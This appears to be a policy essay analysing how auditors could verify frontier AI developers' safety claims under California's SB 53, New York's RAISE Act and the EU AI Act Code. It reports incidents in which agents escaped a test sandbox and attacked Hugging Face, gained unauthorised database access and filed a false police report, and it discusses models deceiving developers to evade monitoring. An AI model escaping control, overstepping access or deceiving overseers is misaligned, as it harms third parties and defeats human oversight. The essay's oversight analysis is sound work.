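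These ratings are coarse. They group all the companies together, so a reader can't tell a detailed policy from a thin one. A text can also cover a risk without requiring any claim that an auditor could test. The state laws only partially cover misuse and unintended behaviour, probably because they focus on catastrophes. For SB 53, that means harm on the scale of $1 billion in property damage, as Fortune notes. An agent that permanently deletes a small firm's records is an example of unintended behaviour that causes far less damage.

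New York's RAISE Act, a law for frontier developers that takes effect on 1 January 2027, leaves the gap on social harms open. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists subjects that the largest developers' safety frameworks must address, including catastrophic risk, deployment decisions, outside evaluation, the security of model weights and incident response. Emotional dependence isn't on that list or among the main proposals in California's November report, as CalMatters summarises them.

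New York has instead addressed some of these harms in separate chatbot laws, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes. One already requires operators of AI companions to remind users regularly that they are talking to a bot and to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. The governor signed another in October 2026, which focuses on minors and restricts emotionally manipulative or sycophantic replies. It takes effect in June 2027.

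These laws specify how a chatbot must behave, so an auditor could check compliance with some of them even if the company made no claims. For example, she could open an account and see whether the reminders appear. "Reasonable efforts" would be harder to check. The company would have to explain how it looks for suicidal thoughts before she could judge whether it follows that method and whether the method is reasonable.

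### When developers have to report

Attaching disclosure duties to model releases is convenient because developers already publish system cards then, and outsiders know when to expect a report. But staff are usually in a hurry before a launch, and they will quickly finish anything that blocks it, even if the result is poor. Safety researchers may spend those weeks rushing a document instead of doing more useful work.

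A report at release also comes late, because by then the company has probably used the model internally for some time and somebody could already have stolen it. If most of the danger comes from internal use, which is plausible at least until AI has much larger effects on the outside world, the report comes after much of the risk. Staff might also start to treat a model as safe because nobody outside has it. A company might never release its most capable model, and a demanding check before release gives it another reason not to. A rule tied to releases would then produce no report on that model. This matters most if internal models get far ahead of public ones, for instance because AI is speeding up the company's research.

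One alternative is to require a report every quarter. Suppose a company starts using a model on 10 January and releases it on 1 June. Under a release-linked rule, outsiders would first read about its risks in June, whereas they could read about them in April in a report on the first quarter. A smaller change would be to let companies report up to a month after a release. Companies would be less rushed, but outsiders would wait even longer.

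Quarterly reports can still come too late. If staff start using a new model the day after a report, outsiders have to judge it for three months by what they know about the previous one. This works reasonably well if models improve gradually and the company keeps a safety margin, such as safeguards strong enough for any model it is likely to train in the next six months. If progress became much faster, companies would struggle to keep that margin and would have to report more often.

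A stricter rule could require a report before anyone at the company uses a model. The report would be ready in time for internal use, but developers would have to rush more to write it, and lawmakers would have to define when "use" begins for models that companies train and adopt in many small steps. Companies would also strongly resist describing products they haven't announced.

A narrower rule could require a report on an unreleased model only if it is clearly more capable than the company's public models and staff have used it for longer than a set period. The rule could exempt models below a certain level of capability and allow a few months' delay so that companies don't reveal their plans. The hard part is defining "clearly more capable". A company could stretch the definition without blatantly breaking the rule, and outsiders wouldn't know that a report was missing, as happened with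 New York's hiring tools. The test would probably work better as a way to decide which models a quarterly report must cover, because everyone knows when that report is due.

New York will require developers to report on a new model by the time they deploy it, and under current guidance, the largest developers are to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, according to the National Law Review.

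### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models left a supposedly isolated test environment, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had been testing two models, one of them unreleased. If the rules had required reports only at release, OpenAI would not have had to report anything about the unreleased model.

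In an earlier incident, in June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports of the incident dated 23 September, about three months later. The complaint, part of a private lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also lists incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police that the press covered in October.

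OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is the company's own count, and it doesn't mean there were 80 cyberattacks.

The attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that agents had got out. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and its stronger safeguards.

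If OpenAI's assurances were as general as the attorney general's summary of them, an auditor could hardly have tested them in June. The auditor might have found staff watching the tests in shifts and concluded that oversight was constant. She could have tested a claim that staff would get an alert within ten minutes of an unlisted connection. The July attack would also have shown that claim to be false, since OpenAI says it heard from Hugging Face days later.

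OpenAI's promises since the attack are also hard to check. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company promised "more isolated" test environments and "significantly more" spending so that it can step in faster when models misbehave. An auditor can't tell whether the new environments are more isolated unless she knows how isolated the old ones were.

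SB 53 had been in force for six months by July, but it didn't clearly require a more precise claim. It makes large developers describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A company could write several pages about that without stating whether its test environments can reach the internet. It could also argue that an attack on one website is far from a catastrophe. The EU code probably comes closer, given its full rating for unintended behaviour, but a company could discuss that risk in general terms and say little about any particular test environment.

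The attorney general brought his case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A law against misleading statements lets a state act on a false claim, but doesn't require a company to make any claims. It may even encourage companies to say less, because a developer that had never described its tests would be harder to accuse of misleading the public about them. The state could still argue that the tests were a nuisance.

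In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted a stronger version of the law, which it had once opposed. California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Its proposals would also require companies to have verified protocols for shutting down their models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days. The proposals aren't binding and need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

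In response to the June incident, Australia announced its own plans on 10 November, including rapid incident reporting and independent evaluations of models. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027.

Independent testing during development could reveal a badly isolated environment if the testers' standards cover the environment as well as the model. The shutdown protocols and faster reports would mostly help after a model has escaped, and a company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI learned of the July attack after it was over, so a 48-hour deadline starting then would have come too late to stop it. If OpenAI had been required to state how it isolated its tests and how quickly staff would get an alert, an auditor could have checked both before July.

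## What US state laws make developers state

California already had a law on frontier AI safety when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

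California's SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't set a standard for the explanation. It also doesn't limit how dangerous a model can be or name any test that developers must run. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California's legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the law "very light-touch".

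### Who has to state what

*California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models: large developers)* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach that threshold. A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the act's duties apply only to these large developers.

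| Statement | Who makes it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed at least yearly; material changes published within 30 days |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | By the time they release a new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of risk assessments and results | Large frontier developers | The public, in the transparency report | Same |
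| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The same office, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |

Developers don't always publish how much computing power they used, and private companies don't have to publish their revenue, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the law applies to a company. The same uncertainty made New York City's hiring law hard to study. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered.

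A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

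The framework must describe how a large developer "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights. Two others are how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company, and internal use itself, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

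The basic transparency report requires much less. A smaller frontier developer only has to give its website address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. An auditor could check all of that in an hour without learning whether the model is dangerous. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card is acceptable if it has the required content.

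The duty to report incidents is narrow. Most incidents that kill or injure nobody count only if they cause damage on the scale of a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Even then, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably have to qualify under this exception, and a company could dispute nearly every part of the definition. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

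### How a policy becomes a checkable claim

Until 2026, a safety framework was mostly a voluntary promise. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, which gives an auditor both a standard and a statement to compare with it.

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and that a safety committee will read the results before release. When the developer releases a model, its transparency report has to summarise the assessment, the result and the laboratory's involvement. An auditor could ask the laboratory for its dated report and check the committee's minutes. If the test never took place, the developer has failed to comply with its own framework, and if it published a statement that the test did take place, it has probably also made a false statement.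 If the test took place but the developer left the result out of the transparency report, the report doesn't comply with the law.

SB 53 leaves the developer to write most of the criteria in its own framework and then holds the developer to them. The framework therefore also determines much of what counts as an omission.

The ban on false statements covers any "materially false or misleading statement" a frontier developer makes about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

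The exception changes what an auditor needs to find out. Suppose a company reports that its model stayed below a danger threshold, and a researcher later discovers that a software bug had marked dangerous answers as harmless. The company has a defence if nobody there could reasonably have known about the bug, but the defence is much weaker if an engineer had reported it a week before publication. The auditor can show that the statement was false by regrading the answers, but to judge whether it was reasonable she needs the engineer's message and its date.

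A company that never ran the test could also struggle to show that its claim was reasonable. The exception therefore gives developers some reason to test before they make a claim, but they can avoid the problem by claiming nothing about the result and promising few tests in their frameworks.

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers. The act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a false sentence that stays on a website for 100 days might be one violation or several.

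Employees are the most likely to know that a statement is false. The act forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

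SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill, and other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. A safety researcher who knows that a developer's claim is false can tell the attorney general, but SB 53 doesn't clearly protect her if she tells the outside auditor who is checking it, because auditors aren't on the list of people to whom employees may safely report.

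### What legislators cut

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it, in response to its opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added the good-faith exception. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists all these changes in its September 2025 analysis.

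Without the audit requirement, nobody has a duty to check developers' required statements before the public relies on them. A large developer still has to describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how involved they were, but it could truthfully report that they were hardly involved. The remaining checks happen afterwards, if an employee, a watchdog group or the attorney general notices something wrong.

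Another cut removed assessments of internal models from public view. Developers instead send the Office of Emergency Services summaries that are exempt from the state's public records law. There is a good case for keeping them confidential, because an account of a weakness in an unreleased model could help somebody steal or misuse it. But an auditor hired by a customer can't compare the confidential summary with the system card unless the developer agrees to show her both.

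Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law in July 2025, while California legislators were still revising SB 53. The proposal would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, and would have made it illegal to lie about complying with the framework. SB 53 has the same core provisions, and Anthropic supported it. Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, the same figure as in the bill before its late amendments. Although Anthropic favoured regulation, its proposal relied on disclosure and penalties for lying rather than compulsory audits, as does the final law.

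Anthropic's plan centred on what developers publish, but SB 53 also requires them to report incidents to the state and to send it summaries of the risks from models that only their own staff use.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles the California law, but it shortens the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours. It also creates an office to handle these reports within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit, a safeguard that California gave up.

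### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project complained that the model apparently lacked the safeguards against deception and sabotage that a High rating is supposed to require. Large developers must now comply with their own safety frameworks, so a missing safeguard could break the law as well as embarrass the developer.

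OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It believed that it needed the safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in testing, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. OpenAI also pointed to the model's system card, where it had tried to clarify wording it called ambiguous.

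An auditor needs different evidence under each reading. If the High rating was enough by itself, she needs to know which safeguards were running at release, which the company's deployment records could probably show. If the model also had to be autonomous, she must judge how long it could work without help. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure that, so it used substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's best scores on benchmarks of autonomous work.

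So an auditor would first have had to decide how to read the framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought the framework clearly required the safeguards. He has an interest in a strict reading of the law, and OpenAI in a lenient one.

One more sentence in the framework could have prevented most of this. OpenAI could have written that the safeguards apply to every model rated High for cybersecurity, regardless of its autonomy. Or it could have required them only for High-rated models that also complete at least half of a named set of tasks that each take a skilled person at least eight hours (these numbers are invented). An auditor could check either version, although the second would still depend on how well the tasks represent autonomy.

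OpenAI's clarification may also have changed its framework. SB 53 allows changes, but a developer that makes a material one must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI didn't have to publish either if the sentence in the system card only explained what the framework had always meant, but if the sentence added a condition, it arguably modified the framework in a document about one model. An auditor would want to see earlier internal guidance to find out how OpenAI's staff had read the rule before they had a model it might apply to.

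The ambiguity would also help OpenAI more against a charge of making a false statement than against a charge of violating its framework. The ban on false statements has an exception that would protect OpenAI if it stated in good faith that it had complied and its reading was reasonable. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no good-faith exception, so OpenAI could face a penalty if a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, even if OpenAI honestly believed that it had complied.

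No court has had to choose. In February the attorney general's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The California Attorney General's press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) later announced a subpoena to OpenAI, but over different events, namely the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents.

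The November lawsuit, brought under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, followed from that inquiry. The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support the unfair competition claim, which can rest on any unlawful business practice. According to International Business Times UK, the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more than either fine.

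The Hugging Face attack revived the argument about the framework. The agents worked independently for days, which seems to meet the autonomy condition OpenAI relied on in February. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now. The July attack involved different models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, but it does make OpenAI's earlier defence harder to reuse.

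### Developers choose their own thresholds

Johnston described SB 53's demands as a low floor, because a company can adopt almost any safety plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* discusses the common complaint that developers evaluate their own work, and adds that they also write the standards for evaluating it.

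A true claim of compliance can mean almost nothing if the threshold is weak. Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards if its model makes novices 10% more likely to produce a dangerous pathogen, and another promises them only if its model can design a new pathogen without help. An auditor could truthfully report that both complied with their frameworks, even if the second had released a far more dangerous model.

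Legislators had reasons to leave the thresholds in SB 53 open. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability, and a number set in 2025 could have been outdated by 2027. The law also requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, so readers could at least spot a very weak framework by comparing it with competitors'. SB 53 is therefore more useful for comparing frameworks than for finding out whether a company passed. An auditor can help by stating the threshold in any conclusion that a developer complied.

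A demanding threshold can still fail if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI promised in its framework to halt development at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" across many well-defended systems. After the Hugging Face attack, several safety experts thought the models looked Critical. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but pointed out that the flaws the agents used might not have been severe enough to meet it. When Fortune asked, OpenAI didn't answer directly and promised a technical report after its review.

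No American law obliged OpenAI to choose the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and in that sense the framework is voluntary, as Nolan describes it. But once OpenAI had published the thresholds, California's SB 53 obliged it to comply with them, so it could no longer ignore its promise to halt without legal risk. The dispute over "all severity levels" therefore had legal consequences, even though OpenAI had written the phrase itself.

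### The incentive to be vague

A law that punishes false statements may lead companies to write statements too vague to be false. A developer that promises to stop a dangerous internal model within an hour breaks that promise if it takes any longer, but the attorney general would have difficulty proving that a developer broke a promise to take "appropriate steps".

Honest mistakes in a transparency report shouldn't be very frightening. Suppose a developer thinks that a precise claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that someone would discover the error one time in five. With the maximum fine, the expected cost is:

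0.05 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The good-faith exception should lower this further. A large developer could easily spend more than that on a lawyer to make the sentence vaguer.

The duty to comply with the framework, however, has no good-faith exception, so a precise promise about the future is riskier for a company than a precise report about the past. Private lawsuits and bad publicity add to the risk in both cases. A developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to publish exact test results but keep words such as "generally" and "where appropriate" in its policies.

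Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge fits this pattern, since version 3.0 of its policy took effect less than two months after SB 53 did. But the timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic gave a different reason for the change and companies were rewriting their frameworks before any law required them to follow one.

SB 53 requires a large developer to address all ten subjects in its framework and to summarise its assessments when it releases a model, but it has no rule about how exact these statements must be. Legislators could have required a few facts in a fixed form, such as the tested version, the date, the threshold and the result. Vague answers, which now help protect a developer from breaking the law, would then violate it.

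Read literally, the rule on changes also lets a developer materially change its framework the day before a release and publish the new version almost a month later. Until then, readers would be comparing the model with a policy the company no longer used. An auditor should therefore ask which version was in force on the release date and who approved it.

### Redactions and missing evidence

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years.

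These rules are stricter than letting a company omit information silently, because a reader can see that something is missing. They also preserve the evidence, so if a company blacks out a test score in 2026, an investigator could still compare the original with the public summary in 2030.

However, SB 53 doesn't give an outside auditor a right to the unredacted copy, so she needs the developer's permission to see it. The attorney general can demand documents in an investigation, but that can be slow and contentious. His complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The complaint presents only one side, but if its account is accurate, an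 auditor without subpoena power could have even more trouble getting information.

Developers need to redact some things, such as a model's best answers about pathogens, and a company that couldn't hide them might stop running the test. But redaction becomes a problem when it also hides the threshold the company used to grade those answers. The STREAM standard suggests having an outsider read the full version and vouch for the summary, which SB 53 allows but doesn't require.

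### Whether agencies can check what they receive

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies three fallacies in laws that require companies to disclose their training data. Policymakers may ask for information that doesn't serve their goal. They may assume that companies will comply even if no one can enforce the rule. And they may expect disclosure to change developers' behavior or the public's understanding, when it often doesn't.

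The second fallacy is the most relevant to SB 53. Developers send confidential summaries of internal risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The office must review reports of critical safety incidents and set up a secure way to receive the summaries, but the act doesn't require it to test the summaries' claims and gives it no right to inspect the models. A company could send four careful summaries a year without anyone at the office having the time or training to question them.

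Safety test results are often easier to check than lists of training data. An agency that receives a list of training documents can hardly reconstruct the data from the finished model, so it may have no way to find out what the company left out. With a safety test, someone who has the model and the questions can run the test again, and someone who has the server logs can count how many times the company ran it. California's agencies may lack the people and access for this work, but it wouldn't require new science.

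An agency could hire specialists or ask an outside evaluator to examine a sample of summaries. New York's choice of a financial regulator may help, because the Department of Financial Services is used to demanding records from reluctant companies. But bank examiners know little about language models, so the department's new office will have to recruit experts who could usually earn far more at AI companies.

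The third fallacy is harder to test this early. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, using anonymised and combined information. Readers may learn, for example, that developers reported twelve incidents, but not which company had nine of them. The report could help legislators decide whether to change the law, but it won't help a hospital choose a model, and it gives developers little reason to worry about their reputations.

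### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all of these duties. Under the US constitution, a valid federal law displaces state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call pre-emption, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. SB 53 also lets developers meet their incident-reporting duties through a federal standard, if the Office of Emergency Services finds that standard at least as strict. California, in turn, bars its cities from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

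In late 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws or withhold money, but overturning those laws would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. California's attorney general said in October 2026 that he had opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation and would keep defending the state's laws.

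He and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general had also written to Congress in September, asking it to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately. At the end of that month, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump in which they promised "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't replace the duties in SB 53, and a company wouldn't owe California a fine for ignoring it.

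A federal law could be more useful to auditors than the state laws are, especially if it required the same precise facts from every developer and funded checks of those facts. Developers would also prefer one set of forms to several. The risk for auditors is that a federal law pre-empts the state laws without imposing equivalent duties. In that case, developers could still publish their frameworks and system cards, but California could no longer penalise them under SB 53 for breaking a framework or misstating whether they had followed it.

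## What the European Union makes developers report

Even if Congress overrode California's law, frontier developers would still have to report on safety to the European Union. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. California makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, but in the EU they give most of the detail in confidence to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

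### The duties in the AI Act

The Act calls a company that puts a model on the EU market its "provider". The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the duties that come with every general-purpose model. The provider must:

- write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results, which the AI Office and national authorities can request
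- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers have to publish only the summary of training content, and readers can't tell from it whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. An auditor could easily confirm that a developer had assessed a risk, but Article 55 provides little basis for judging the assessment.

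### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to fill in the detail of the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter commits signatories to writing a safety framework and a report on each model (the text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*).

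In the framework, a signatory must set measurable tiers of capability for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. At least one tier for each risk must exceed what the model can currently do. The signatory must also describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. California's SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it approaches its thresholds. Under the Code, the developer still chooses the thresholds, but it must justify them and make them measurable.

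At least once a year, the developer must check whether it has followed its framework and record every time it didn't and why. An auditor would probably ask for that record first.

The Safety and Security Model Report resembles a system card, but the developer gives it to the AI Office. The developer must submit it by the time it releases the model, without redactions unless national security laws require them. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer first sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model.

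In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which auditors need to know.

The developer must update the report when it has reason to think something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, a model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

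A developer doesn't have to write a Model Report until it puts a model on the market, so a model used only by the developer's own staff may never have one. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. However, the attack could have obliged OpenAI to update its report on a similar model it had already released.

Signatories must publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must include "high-level descriptions" of the results and the safeguards. A developer could arguably satisfy this with a paragraph saying that it had tested the model for cyber risk, added filters and found the remaining risk acceptable, which would give an outside auditor almost nothing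 to check.

### When outsiders have to test the model

Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model for systemic risks. These evaluators can't depend on the developer financially or be under its control. The developer must give them enough access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

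A developer can go without outside evaluators in two situations. In one, it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exemption applies when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not know of any other reason to think it is riskier. The reference model must usually have been through the full risk assessment, but any model on the market before the Code came out also counts, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore skip outside tests of a new model because it resembles a 2025 model that no outsider had tested either. This exemption mostly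 helps with smaller, cheaper models, since a new flagship will almost certainly outscore anything from early 2025.

A developer that uses either exemption has to justify it in the Model Report. The AI Office can dispute the justification, but customers may never learn that no outsider tested the model.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe. They normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. By comparison, METR had to get OpenAI's approval for the text of its GPT-5.6 Sol post. This part of the Code could give the public more evidence than the official summaries do.

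All of these outsiders evaluate the model. The Code doesn't require anyone to audit the claims in the Model Report.

### Who signed

The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

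Meta still has to comply with the Act. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", but the Act doesn't say what would qualify. The developer could submit a document much like a Model Report, or argue that a different process controls the risks equally well. An auditor could judge a signatory by the Code's specific commitments, but for a company that refused to sign, she would first have to decide what "adequate" means. She would probably use the Code as a comparison, and the company could object that it never agreed to the Code.

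### A claim that cyber risk is acceptable

Suppose a signatory wants to release version 3 of its model and reports that the cyber risk is acceptable. Under its framework, a model reaches the top tier if it breaks into a simulated, well-defended company network in at least 10% of attempts. With its safeguards off, version 3 succeeded in 8 of 200 attempts, or 4%. (These numbers are invented.)

Besides reporting the 4%, the developer must describe the test, how it scored the attempts, how it tried to bring out the model's full ability and, where possible, how human experts performed. It must also compare the risk with and without safeguards, attach any available reports from outside evaluators, and explain how it decided to go ahead.

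It must also include a safety margin, because the testers may have missed some of the model's ability, the model may improve, and attackers may get around the safeguards. The margin here is smaller than it looks, because with only 200 attempts the true success rate could be about 7% even if the developer did everything right.

The developer must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but the Code lets it use words rather than numbers. It could call the harm "unlikely" and its impact "high". An auditor could repeat the 200 attacks, but she would struggle to prove that "unlikely" was false.

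The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. Suppose a bug in its scoring software marked 20 successful attacks as failures. The true result would be 28 successes in 200 attempts, or 14%, which is above the threshold. The chance that five random transcripts include none of those 20 is:

C(180, 5) / C(200, 5) ≈ 0.59

An official who read all five transcripts carefully would therefore miss the bug 59% of the time. If she read 50, she would miss it less than 1% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, so the rule works well if the office's staff ask for one and have time to read it.

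| Reader | What they get about version 3's cyber risk |
|---|---|
| AI Office | The framework and Model Report, with more evidence on request |
| Outside evaluators | Access to the model, and their own results |
| Companies building on the model | Documentation of its abilities and limitations |
| The public | A summary, if the Code requires one, and anything the evaluators publish |

### What the Commission can demand

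The Commission couldn't enforce these duties for their first year, which ended on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the delay as a grace period in which developers could work with the AI Office.

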